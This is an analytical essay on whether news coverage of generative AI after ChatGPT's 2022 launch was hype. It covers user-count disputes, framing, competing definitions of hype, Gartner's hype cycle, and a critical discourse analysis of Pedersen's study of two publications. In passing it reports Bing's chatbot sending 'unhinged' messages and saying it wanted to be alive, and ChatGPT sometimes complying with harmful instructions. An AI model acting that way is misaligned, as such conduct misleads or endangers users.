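# AI hype in established news coverage of generative AI, and its effect on public expectations

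## The launch of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people use by typing messages in ordinary language and reading the replies. It runs on generative AI, which means AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Its replies come from a large language model, a program that uses patterns in a huge body of text to calculate which word is likely to come next, and builds each answer word by word.

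Neither chatbots nor language models were new when ChatGPT launched, but no earlier one had drawn so many users so fast, and journalists had never written so much about AI. Scholars disagree about whether this coverage was hype. Some hold that it raised expectations of generative AI beyond what the evidence supported, and that the public came to expect too much. Others find the same coverage cautious or plainly fearful. The question has some practical importance because, as Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, news coverage may affect research, adoption and regulation.

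### The first six months

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose reconstructed the launch in a column of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose wrote that in mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some feared that a rival might release one first, and they wanted feedback that would help with GPT-4, a stronger model that was almost ready. Some employees thought that a chatbot on an ageing model would bore people. The launch post also presented ChatGPT modestly, as a free "research preview" that sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, could answer a question in one wording but fail in another, and would sometimes comply with harmful instructions (OpenAI, 2022).

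OpenAI staff who knew of the launch bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2023). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced a million users within five days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then spent part of the winter playing the product down. He called it "incredibly limited", and when Brockman tweeted that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. Roose's sources said Altman feared a backlash from regulators and inflated expectations of later releases.

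Other institutions reacted quickly. New York City and other school districts banned ChatGPT to keep students from turning in machine-written homework. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on its own AI products. Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, made another deal with the company, which Roose valued at $10 billion.

On 1 February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any consumer application before it. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported the estimate for Reuters and said it was based on traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Two days later Roose wrote of "more than 30 million users", citing two people with knowledge of the numbers. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but a threefold gap is large. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off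 an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the lower figure much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic from information that some browser extensions collect. The higher figure was repeated more widely, and came to be stated as fact. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, quotes a piece in The Economist of 20 April that gives the 100 million monthly users without calling the number an estimate.

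Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, which included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's announcement was very different in tone from OpenAI's post in November. Microsoft (2023) promised that people would "feel the wonder of creation", and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI would "fundamentally change every software category". The announcement described safeguards but did not list the chatbot's faults. The press reported those later that month, under headlines about a chatbot that sent "unhinged" messages and said it wanted to be alive.

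OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, introduced its chatbot Claude on the same day. An open letter of 22 March asked AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, warned that AI could kill people. By then, Altman was calling for "some sort of global licensing and regulatory framework".

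A million people had tried ChatGPT before most of the news stories about it were published. Columbia Journalism Review examined data on online and television news and found that journalists noticed ChatGPT early, but online coverage did not pick up much until January and February 2023, around when BuzzFeed, Microsoft and Google made their announcements. Television stations began running items nearly every day at about the same time, led by the business channel CNBC. Ryazanov and colleagues, who counted articles on 18 heavily visited news sites, place the upturn somewhat earlier, around the launch itself. They found more than six times as many articles in the half-year after the launch as in the half-year before.

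### Legacy news, and why scholars study it

Most research on the question looks at legacy news, that is, established news organisations with editorial staff: newspapers of record, news magazines, agencies and broadcasters, including their websites. This is not where everybody learned about AI. In a survey that Northeastern University (2023) ran among 1,001 US adults, respondents could name several sources of news and information about AI:

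| Source | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Social networks | 52% |
| Television and radio | 51% |
| Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok | 46% |
| Friends and family | 35% |
| Newspapers and magazines, in print or online | 29% |
| Podcasts | 19% |
| Blogs and newsletters | 12% |

Newspapers rank low in the survey as a source of information about AI, but legacy news as a whole does not, because much of what people hear about AI on television and radio comes from broadcasters with newsrooms. The social-media figure is hard to interpret, since a person who reads a BBC story through a link on Facebook might tick social networks, newspapers or both. Still, the press was not the public's only source of information about AI. By the time of the survey, 31% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar text generator themselves.

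The forum r/ChatGPT opened on the discussion site Reddit one day after ChatGPT's launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 137,154 posts from the forum, attributes ChatGPT's early success at least partly to its spread on Twitter and Reddit. The study presents this as background and does not test it, but it is consistent with how soon the forum opened.

One reason to study legacy news is that many people had nothing else to check it against. In a Fox News poll of April 2023, about half of US voters said they were not very familiar, or not at all familiar, with programs like ChatGPT. Newspapers also keep dated archives that anyone with access can search, so two researchers can read and debate the same articles, which is much harder with a personal video feed. A third reason is that newspapers claim to be accurate. Pedersen chose The Globe and Mail, a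 Canadian newspaper of record, and The Economist for their editorial codes and standing, while noting that students and teachers also get their news elsewhere.

Hype in The Economist is more informative than hype in a tabloid because it is less expected there, but it is weaker evidence of what most people read. Ryazanov and colleagues complain that the research in general relies heavily on The New York Times and a few similar titles, which many readers cannot open without paying. They used 18 free sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and The Times of India, and had to leave out The New York Times and The Washington Post because both charge for access. The two kinds of sample cover different parts of the press, so findings from one may not hold for the other.

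### Agenda setting and framing

Media scholars distinguish two ways news can affect readers. Agenda setting influences which subjects people think about, because a subject that fills the news for weeks comes to seem important, whatever the stories say. A story can also influence how people think about a subject through framing, the selection and wording that make some aspects stand out and leave others aside.

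Take an imaginary company that releases Quill, a free chatbot that writes letters of complaint to landlords. In the first week 200,000 tenants sign up. In the company's own test, nine letters in ten needed no correction and the tenth contained a mistake. An association of lawyers had asked the company to wait. One newspaper might open its story like this:

> Tenants who cannot afford a lawyer can now get a letter of complaint in seconds from Quill, a free chatbot. Quill gained 200,000 users in its first week, and nine in ten of its letters need no correction.

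Another might begin:

> One in ten letters written by Quill, a new chatbot, contains a mistake, and 200,000 tenants have already signed up to use it. Lawyers had asked the company behind it to hold it back.

Both openings draw on the same facts, but the optimistic one leaves out the lawyers and the worried one leaves out the tenants who have no lawyer. Their agenda-setting effect is the same, since each puts Quill in front of readers who might otherwise have read about rents. Both also omit the company as the source of the accuracy figure and any discussion of whether the letters get anything repaired. A reader who compared the two for balance would probably miss these shared omissions.

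Similar frames circulated before ChatGPT. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a nationally representative panel and found people describing AI in terms of "social progress" and of "Pandora's box". People who followed technology news were more likely to mention either one. This is only a correlation, and people who already have strong ideas about AI may seek out news about it. Journalists also combine the two frames, as in the standfirst of Kahn's (2023) Fortune feature of 25 January, *The inside story of ChatGPT*: Altman's AI future "could be spectacular—unless it goes spectacularly wrong".

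People were signing up for ChatGPT by the hundred thousand in the first week of December, before news coverage became heavy. The press was therefore at least partly following public interest, whereas the usual worry about agenda setting is that the press creates it. The later coverage may still have drawn in the next wave of users.

### The argument in four premises

Pedersen gives an explicit version of the case against the press. She holds that students took up generative AI through "emotional appeals to the technology's superiority and threats of inevitable further deployment", at a time of heavy hype. Her subject is higher education. Extended to the public at large, the argument has four premises:

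1. Coverage of generative AI in legacy news after November 2022 was hype.
2. It worked partly through superiority appeals, which present an AI system as better than people in order to impress or frighten the reader, and through inevitability claims, which state or assume that the technology will spread whatever anyone decides.
3. It changed what the public expected of generative AI, and what people did about it.
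4. Those expectations were too high.

The conclusion is that legacy news misled the public about generative AI. It depends on every premise except Premise 2, which only describes the means. If the coverage changed nobody's expectations, it may have been bad journalism, but it did not mislead the public. If the expectations turned out to be roughly right, the complaint fails no matter how hyped the coverage was.

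The claim that people expected too much of generative AI is doubtful on one point, how widely the technology would spread. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Someone who read in early 2023 that chatbots would soon be everywhere, and believed it, was not far wrong. Expectations about what chatbots would do to jobs or schools have to be checked separately.

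The order of events is a problem for Pedersen's view that the coverage had an effect. The first million users arrived before most of the articles, and word of mouth online could also explain why they came. Nor did most Americans say that the news had made them optimistic. When Northeastern University asked how media reports about AI affected their view of the future, 29% said the reports made them optimistic, 33% said pessimistic and 38% said neither. The survey does not settle much, because people are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

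The dispute over superiority and inevitability is mostly about how to interpret individual sentences. A newspaper that reports a chatbot's high score in a law exam may be trying to impress readers or just reporting the result. A columnist who writes that the technology will spread may be making an ordinary forecast.

The remaining premise, on which the others depend, is that the coverage was hype. Columbia Journalism Review found plenty of alarmist headlines, but also reporters who explained how chatbots go wrong and told readers to double-check the answers. Ryazanov and colleagues found more talk of danger after the launch than before it. Pedersen counts both dread and awe as hype, so she would not see this finding as an objection. If hype means only exaggerated promises, however, the finding is evidence against her.

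## What counts as hype

In everyday speech, hype is public talk that raises expectations of something beyond what the evidence supports. *Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012) follows the Oxford English Dictionary in tracing the modern sense to James Baldwin's 1962 novel *Another Country*, in which a character tells a more sheltered friend that life is "the biggest hype around". The word still suggests a swindle, and calling something hype is usually an accusation.

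Scholars have proposed several other definitions. Some have little to do with whether a claim is true, and some do not apply to single articles.

### Claims beyond the evidence

The everyday sense of "hype" is fairly easy to apply to claims about the present. Suppose the maker of Quill, the imaginary chatbot that writes letters for tenants, announces that the letters never contain mistakes, although the company's own test found mistakes in one letter out of ten. The claim is exaggerated, and a newspaper that prints it without checking passes the exaggeration on to readers.

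Forecasts are harder to judge, because nobody can check a claim like "within five years no tenant will need a lawyer" on the day it appears. The evidence people had at the time is a better test than the outcome, since a wild guess may come true and a careful forecast may fail. In December 2022, for example, forecasters had only a week of ChatGPT sign-ups to go on. Someone who wrote then that a tenth of the world's adults would certainly be using it within three years was hyping it, even though roughly that happened.

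A writer can also exaggerate without writing anything false. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became hyped, recalls the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" reasoning, in which a writer begins with something that might become possible and soon treats it as settled. For example, an article might ask what would happen if Quill could argue in court, then spend ten paragraphs on how judges should prepare. Each sentence is defensible, but readers may well conclude that Quill is nearly ready to argue in court.

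### Hype rhetoric and rising attention

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, needed a definition that works on newspaper archives. Theirs has two criteria, and both must hold:

1. The coverage contains hype rhetoric, such as superlatives and talk of revolutions, breakthroughs and disruption, which heightens expectations.
2. Media attention to the subject has increased.

Hype is easier to measure when it is defined by rhetoric and volume of coverage, because researchers don't have to check whether the claims are true. Trained coders can identify the rhetoric, and a database search gives the number of articles.

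The second criterion, high attention, can be judged in relative or absolute terms. Sociologists who study expectations usually look at the relative increase, so 50 articles a year may be enough if there were far fewer before. Communication scholars care more about absolute volume, since a subject that takes up a large share of the news can shape public debate in a way that 50 articles cannot. Vicsek and colleagues therefore add the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the rhetoric is present, coverage is rising and the total is large. They give no figure for "large", though they think the coverage after ChatGPT's release may have qualified.

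A relative increase in attention also depends on the starting year. Vicsek and colleagues studied three American newspapers in the year to June 2022, when there were fewer articles on AI than in 2019 but many more than in the early 2010s. They concluded that AI was not in a hype phase, partly because they found little hype rhetoric.

Vicsek and colleagues counted a statement as hype rhetoric only if it expressed expectations that ranged from extremely positive to grandiose, so predictions of doom did not qualify. They acknowledge that other scholars include dystopian fears, and that disagreements over whether hype hides risks often come down to the definition. They also apply the term "hype" to a subject over a period, so one gushing article in a quiet year contains hype rhetoric but does not make its subject hyped.

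### Awe and dread

Pedersen defines AI hype as "sensationalized or hyperbolic" description of AI, whether it expresses awe or dread, and notes that such descriptions generally assume AI will have a large impact in the future. She sorted the hype she found into four themes: the overwhelming scope of the technology's capabilities; impending job loss; anthropomorphism (describing a machine in human terms); and vulnerability, fear and existential risk. Her definition doesn't depend on the volume of coverage, so a single paragraph can be hype.

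Coverage that expresses dread of AI can be hype, just as awed coverage can. A columnist who warns that a chatbot will wipe out the legal profession gives readers much the same idea of its abilities as an advertisement would.

Some dangers are real, and journalists have to be able to report them. The word "sensationalized" should exclude sober warnings, but Pedersen defines her themes partly by subject. A measured article about jobs that a chatbot might replace matches her second theme in subject but not in tone, so two careful readers could disagree about whether to include it.

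### Promotion and indifference to truth

Powers, who writes mostly about popular music, defines hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion", which ends in "a crisis of value". Promotion includes advertisements, press releases and anything else that looks like promotion, whatever its author intended. It circulates when it reaches many audiences in a limited time and raises their expectations together. The value may be money, reputation or attention, and the crisis comes when the subject of the hype cannot meet those expectations.

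One of Powers's examples is the Black Kids, a band from Florida. In the autumn of 2007 they had four recorded songs and no record contract, yet they won praise from the music site Pitchfork and The New York Times, until a music blog demanded that the hype stop. The example fits the definition well. But if hype has to end in a crisis, nobody can be sure that something is hype while expectations are still rising.

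Bareis builds on Powers's definition but drops the element of crisis, arguing that somebody always profits from hype, even as it fades. Bareis defines hype as a "social dynamic created through emotional staging and circulation" of an attractive development that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". "Hypers", such as company heads and investors, exploit uncertainty about the future to gain attention, followers and money. They also need an audience that passes the message on, including journalists and ordinary users. Journalists can therefore contribute to hype that they did not start and do not believe.

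Bareis compares hypers with the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter is, in Frankfurt's words, "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are", and hides this lack of concern. Bareis concludes that hype can't be understood in terms of evidence and plausibility, because hypers ignore objections based on them or turn those objections to their own use.

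This account explains persuasively why fact-checking so often fails to stop hype. It is less consistent as a definition, because showing that a promise is "exaggerated and implausible" requires comparing it with the evidence. Indifference is also a state of mind, and a researcher with only a transcript may not be able to tell it from sincere enthusiasm. A founder who honestly believes that Quill will abolish lawyers is not a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, but the effect on readers may be the same.

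*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, takes the social view further and treats hype as a system embedded in journalism's norms, its labour politics and the rhetoric of the technology industry, rather than as a property of individual articles.

### Promises that change the future

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future affect what people do now, whether or not those statements are true. Scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002 to study this, and Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for their momentum. This is especially true before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field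 as the study of how expectations arise and circulate informally, so the promises it covers need not be official forecasts.

The central idea is that hype is performative, meaning that it changes the present by shaping what people expect. Vicsek and colleagues cite *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) for this idea.

1. **Promise.** The company announces that within two years Quill will handle a tenant's whole case, from the first letter to the hearing. It has no such product.
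2. **Attention.** Newspapers report the announcement. Tenants' groups, city councils and rival companies hear of it, and some begin to plan for it.
3. **Money.** Investors cannot test a product that does not exist, but they can see that others are interested, and they do not want to miss out. They put in $20 million, and a city council pays for a trial.
4. **Obligation.** The people who paid now want results. They turn the vague promise into requirements, such as a version that can fill in court forms by spring. The company hires engineers and lawyers to meet them.

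If the spring version works, the company gains credibility for its next promise. If it fails, the company may get more time, scale down its claims or lose its backers. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the field, called this a promise-requirement cycle.

Suppose Quill does handle whole cases two years after the announcement, partly because people acted on it. The announcement still went beyond the evidence when the company made it. Someone who had dismissed it as false would have missed this influence, which is why many scholars in the field prefer to ask what effects a promise had.

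However, performativity does not explain why some promises bring about the future they describe and others collapse, and researchers who pick famous successes will overestimate the power of promises. The obligation can also be weak, because the public has often moved on by the time anyone can judge the result. Even success does not show that a promise did good, since the council might have spent the same money on legal aid. The sociologists still compare promises with results. In its own description, the Expectations Network says that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

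### Gartner's hype cycle

Companies have a much simpler picture of how expectations develop. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, contrast the academic study of expectations with the models that consultancies sell to guide investment. The best-known model is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology against time, in five phases:

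| Phase | What is supposed to happen |
|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or early demonstration attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Success stories multiply, and companies fear being left behind |
| Trough of disillusionment | Results disappoint, and the press turns to the problems |
| Slope of enlightenment | Improved products appear, and people learn what they are good for |
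| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream use takes off |

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented the curves as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality" and a guide to when to adopt a technology. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, found that the chart's purpose had changed over time. Their chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* quotes Fenn's recollection that the chart began as "an adopter beware type of message". It later also became a tool for timing, and a company willing to take risks might treat the trough as a good moment to adopt. The chart can thus affect the course of a technology it is only supposed to describe.

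The hype cycle curve does not work well as a general law. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases, and their results did not match Gartner's reports. According to an analysis of all the firm's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016, quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, the median technology does not follow the cycle, and people think it does because they remember the technologies that were overhyped and later succeeded. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

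AI fits the hype cycle poorly. It has had several "summers" of high expectations and "winters" of disappointment. In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues searched, coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose far higher in 2023. They report that scholars have criticised the cycle as a "folk theory", a plausible story that people in a trade share without much proof.

The curve may still describe what happens under certain conditions. *Modeling Hype*, a computer model in which expectations, media attention and technical progress influence one another, produced an overshoot of expectations in preliminary simulations. But a journalist who writes that generative AI has reached the "peak of inflated expectations" is predicting a slump and, if the whole curve applies, a recovery. The evidence doesn't show that either generally follows, so the phrase may be an unsupported forecast even though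 it sounds like a caution against hype.

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about a press release that promises a revolution, arouses great excitement and has no evidence behind it. They come apart over less obvious cases. Suppose that coverage of Quill is rising, and consider the following:

- **An accurate superlative.** A reporter calls Quill the fastest-growing legal service in history, and it is.
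- **A sober falsehood.** A dry news item states that nine in ten of Quill's letters need no correction. The true figure is six in ten.
- **A credulous warning.** A columnist attacks the company for throwing thousands of housing lawyers out of work, and takes its word that Quill can replace them. It cannot.
- **Heavy neutral coverage.** Newspapers print hundreds of accurate, plainly worded articles about Quill in a month.

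The table shows whether each would count as hype, or contribute to it:

| Case | Exaggeration | Vicsek and colleagues | Pedersen | Bareis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate superlative | No | Yes | Yes, if the tone is sensational | No |
| Sober falsehood | Yes | No | Probably not | Only as part of an emotional campaign |
| Credulous warning | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Heavy neutral coverage | No | No | No | No |

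Some of these entries are debatable. The accurate superlative is a "no" for Bareis because the definition requires exaggeration, but someone who hypes a product without caring about the truth will sometimes be accurate by accident, and may present the claim just as emotionally. The credulous warning hardly presents Quill as an attractive development, but Bareis notes that hype often plays on hope and fear together, and borrows the term "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have. For example, a company with a poor product might welcome a public debate about whether the product is too capable.

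The sociology of expectations has no column because, under that approach, the effect of a claim depends on how people respond to it. Any of the four examples could matter if investors, councils or tenants acted on it. The false claim in sober language might matter most, since people who distrust superlatives may trust a figure in a dry report. Something like this may have happened when the press repeated the estimate of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users as fact, though it is not certain that the figure was wrong.

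Heavy neutral coverage is hype only under a definition proposed by the media scholar Peter Vasterman. According to Powers, Vasterman defines a "media-hype" as a wall-to-wall news wave that a single event sets off and that then reinforces itself, as journalists look for similar incidents and follow up one another's stories. Vasterman wanted to identify such waves without first condemning them as distortion. By his definition, coverage of ChatGPT could be a media-hype even if every article were accurate, as long as newsrooms had kept the wave going by responding to one another's coverage. Powers objects that counting stories does not eliminate judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether journalists are making news or reporting it.

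Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same articles without any of them making a mistake. In a hypothetical set of 100 articles about generative AI, ten promise a revolution, 30 warn in dramatic language of mass unemployment or catastrophe, and 60 do neither. A researcher who follows Vicsek and colleagues finds hype rhetoric in ten articles and may well report that the press was restrained. One who follows Pedersen finds sensational language in 40 and reports substantial hype. A third, who wants to know how much the press exaggerated, has to check the claims in all 100, and might find that some of the ten don't exaggerate and some of the 60 do.

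The argument that legacy news misled the public depends on hype meaning exaggeration, as it does in everyday use. Accurate superlatives don't mislead readers, and a promise that later came true didn't raise their expectations too high, even if it was reckless when it was made. Counts of hype rhetoric are useful evidence only to the extent that grand language and unsupported claims occur together, which researchers have to check. Fearful coverage needs the same check, because people who are afraid of losing their jobs to ChatGPT believe it can do those jobs, and they may be expecting too much of it.

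## How critical discourse analysis finds hype in a news text

Critical discourse analysis (CDA) is the close study of how wording in texts expresses and sustains power. It looks for what a writer takes for granted or leaves out. Analysts would miss these if they only counted superlatives to measure how grand the wording is or checked whether the claims are true. Pedersen used CDA on The Globe and Mail and The Economist, so much of her case against the press depends on what the method can show.

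CDA is a family of approaches with no single procedure. Breeze (2011) found in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* that most definitions share a more or less political concern with ideology and power, and an interest in how language helps maintain them. Practitioners do not claim to be neutral. In *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning*, the British linguist Norman Fairclough describes CDA as a way to show how "forms of social life can damage people unnecessarily" and how people can change those forms.

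### How three founders connect wording with power

Fairclough popularised the name with his 1989 book *Language and Power*. Fairclough (1993), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and the Marketization of Public Discourse*, used the method to study how British universities had begun to write like advertisers. He asks about any piece of language on three levels:

- **Text:** What vocabulary and grammar does it contain, and how do its parts fit together?
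- **Discourse practice:** How did people produce and distribute it, and how do others interpret it?
- **Social practice:** What part does it play in relations of power?

Production and reading connect the text with society. The way people produce a text leaves "traces" in it, and readers use "cues" to interpret it. Suppose a newspaper with only two reporters prints most of a press release about Quill, the imaginary chatbot for tenants. A slogan such as "justice in every pocket" is a trace of the company's marketing department. The newspaper's name at the top of the page is a cue that leads readers to take the slogan for a reporter's judgement. Fairclough calls his analysis critical because such connections are often unclear even to the people involved, and he thinks this helps the powerful stay powerful.

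Van Dijk (2014) argues in *Discourse-Cognition-Society* that words and social structures are too different for one to cause the other directly. Any influence has to pass through people's minds, which is why he calls his approach socio-cognitive. Readers build a mental model of the events in a story, often with opinions and feelings attached. Writers put only part of their own model into words and expect readers to supply the rest from common knowledge. Readers also draw on personal memories, so they may end up with a model the writer did not intend. For example, a tenant and a lawyer who read that Quill "wins its first case" will probably picture the event differently.

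van Dijk adds that people get most of their general knowledge about the world beyond their daily lives from particular stories, mostly in the media. Someone who had never used a chatbot in early 2023 might have formed an idea of all chatbots from a few striking reports about one.

van Leeuwen (2007), in *Legitimation in discourse and communication*, studied how writers answer the question "Why should we do this?" His material was children's books, brochures for parents and other texts about the first day at school. He set aside whatever described the events and looked at what remained. Writers justified schooling by appeal to authority, to moral values, to its purposes or to "the way things are", and by telling stories. Some of the justifications are easy to miss. In one children's book autumn is on its way, so Mark and Mandy will have to start school, as if the starting age were a season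 and not an official's decision. van Leeuwen calls this naturalization.

### One sentence from The Economist

Pedersen quotes the opening sentence of *ChatGPT could replace telemarketers, teachers and traders*, a short Economist article of 14 April 2023 about a chart, as an example of hype about job loss: "After decades of blue-collar jobs being snatched up by machines ...".

An analyst might begin by looking at who does what in the text. In this text, machines snatch, chatbots breathe, and nobody else does anything. CDA scholars are often suspicious of the passive voice because it lets a writer leave out whoever is responsible, as in "jobs were lost". Here the writer uses the passive but names the machine as the culprit, leaving out the owner, who in a real factory buys the machine in order to employ fewer people.

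The machines act on jobs and collars rather than people. "White collars" stands for office workers and sets up a pun on breathing down someone's neck. Both verbs suggest intent, since snatching means grabbing something its owner wants to keep, and breathing down someone's neck means pursuing them closely. Van Leeuwen observed that the more power a role carries, the more often writers portray the people in it as acting on purpose, and this sentence portrays software that way.

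To find what the writer takes for granted, the analyst can deny the main clause. Even if chatbots are *not* breathing down anyone's collar, the sentence still implies that machines have been taking blue-collar jobs for decades. The writer presupposes this, meaning they treat it as something readers already accept, and the word "now" presents chatbots as the next step. Presupposing things is not sinister in itself, because texts always make assumptions, as Haig puts it in *Notes for Norman Fairclough's Analysing Discourse*. But this assumption is incomplete. Three weeks later, The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* pointed out that the countries with the most automation, such as Japan and South Korea, had the least unemployment.

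Employers are missing from the sentence, although a chatbot cannot dismiss anybody. With the employers put back, it might read:

> For decades manufacturers have replaced workers with machines. Now other employers may replace office staff with chatbots.

Naming employers as the actor is duller, but it makes a reader wonder which employers would cut jobs and whether they want to. A Washington Post article from June 2023 took this approach and mentioned companies and their "cost-cutting", but the website that quoted it used the headline *ChatGPT is Already Taking Jobs*. Other outlets also made the machine the actor. The Nation used the title *AI Comes for the Writers*, and Fortune (2023) wrote of work that chatbots were likely to take over. These few hand-picked examples don't show how common the pattern was.

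An analyst working at Fairclough's level of production and reading would look at where The Economist got its material. One source was an OpenAI study in which people and AI rated how well language models could do 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations. The article identifies OpenAI as the creator of ChatGPT, so readers can allow for the company's interest. They may also discount the opening line, because they are used to magazines starting research digests with a joke.

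At the level of society, the analyst might argue that blaming machines excuses employers and makes AI look powerful, which helps the companies that sell it. The text gives little support for this last step, which depends on a theory about who benefits and on readers taking the grammar more seriously than the joke.

Further down the article, the writer states, "This automation should not be feared", and warns that studies of this kind may overstate how much work AI can take over. The writer adds in the last paragraph that many businesses "may also lack the IT architecture or inclination" to adopt it. Employers, who are absent from the earlier sentence, therefore do eventually appear in the article, as people who can decide against adopting AI.

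The same article contains something close to each of van Leeuwen's four forms of legitimation, all used to justify automating office work.

| Form | Reason it offers | Example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | An authority supports it, or most people do it | Estimates from Goldman Sachs, a bank |
| Moral evaluation | It is good | It could "unshackle workers from mundane tasks" |
| Rationalization | It is useful, or fits the way things are | It could raise world GDP by 7% in a decade |
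| Mythopoesis | A story shows what happens to those who do it, or don't | A university apologised for a condolence email written with ChatGPT |

The four forms fit the article only loosely. The experts in van Leeuwen's school texts recommend things, whereas Goldman Sachs only makes forecasts. The condolence email is a cautionary tale against automation, and van Leeuwen notes that writers can use all four forms to criticise a practice as well as defend it. An analyst who quoted only the first three rows would make the article look like an advertisement.

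### Pedersen's study of two publications

Pedersen applied CDA to a larger set of texts. She searched the ProQuest news database for "ChatGPT" in the two publications up to 20 May 2023. After her research assistant removed duplicates, 91 articles remained, 71 from The Globe and Mail and 20 from The Economist. ChatGPT was not always their main subject. A search for 17 education-related terms, such as "student", "professor", "exam" and "learn", reduced the set to 55.

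Pedersen then looked for recurring themes and settled on four. The assistant identified where the themes occurred in the 55 articles, and the study reports the number of articles for each theme. Finally, Pedersen chose representative quotations and interpreted them. The percentages below are shares of the education articles from each publication.

| Theme | The Globe and Mail (44 articles) | The Economist (11 articles) | Both (55 articles) |
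|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming scope of capabilities | 19 (43%) | 8 (73%) | 27 (49%) |
| Impending job loss | 14 (32%) | 4 (36%) | 18 (33%) |
| Anthropomorphism | 5 (11%) | 1 (9%) | 6 (11%) |
| Vulnerability, fear and existential risk | 17 (39%) | 2 (18%) | 19 (35%) |

The counts add up to 70 across 55 articles, so some articles contained more than one theme. Pedersen does not report how many contained none, and her figures would fit any number of hyped articles from 27 to 55. Each article in The Economist accounts for nine percentage points, so the differences between the two publications may not mean much.

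Some of the passages she quotes are extravagant. One contributor to The Globe and Mail wrote that AI could "save our planet" and insisted that this was no exaggeration. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The Economist that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

Other examples are mild. Ben Harvey, a librarian, wrote in The Globe and Mail in December 2022 that students could use ChatGPT to "slap together passable critical writing in seconds". Pedersen presents this as harsh commentary on the scope of the software's abilities, but ChatGPT could do what Harvey described, and "passable" is modest praise. She also counted 53 forms of the word "cheat" in the Globe and Mail articles. That does show alarm, but school districts were banning ChatGPT over cheating, and newspapers could not reasonably have ignored the problem.

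Pedersen argues that the four themes "function intertextually", meaning that they strengthen one another. Awe at what ChatGPT can do makes professionals look weak, so the loss of their jobs seems the logical next step. Describing the machine in human terms makes catastrophe easier to imagine, because software that can "lie" sounds like software that could turn on people. Pedersen uses the word loosely, since Fairclough generally uses "intertextuality" for the ways one text incorporates others, for instance by quoting them. But her idea is plausible, as The Economist moves straight from chatbots that have "leapfrogged humans in some tasks" to 300 million redundant jobs.

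Researchers could test this idea with the study's own data, but not with the published counts. If the capability and job-loss themes were unrelated, about nine of the 55 articles would contain both by chance (27 × 18 ÷ 55). If 15 articles contained both, that would be some evidence that the themes go together, although it would not show that readers connect them.

Among her examples of hype about job loss, Pedersen quotes a passage in which The Economist notes that 14 of the 20 occupations most exposed to AI are teachers, "But only the bravest government would replace teachers with AI". The article goes on to argue that mass unemployment is unlikely, partly because regulation and unions slow change. It accepts that AI has impressive abilities but denies that job losses must follow. Pedersen does print the article's title, which says that readers' jobs are probably safe, and a writer can spread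 a fear while arguing against it, but the passage is still a strange example of hype.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Pedersen reports no measure of agreement between coders. In a content analysis, two people normally code some of the same articles separately, and the researcher reports how often they agreed, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two coders who each tossed a coin for every article would still agree about half the time. It matters most for vague categories such as "overwhelming scope of capabilities."

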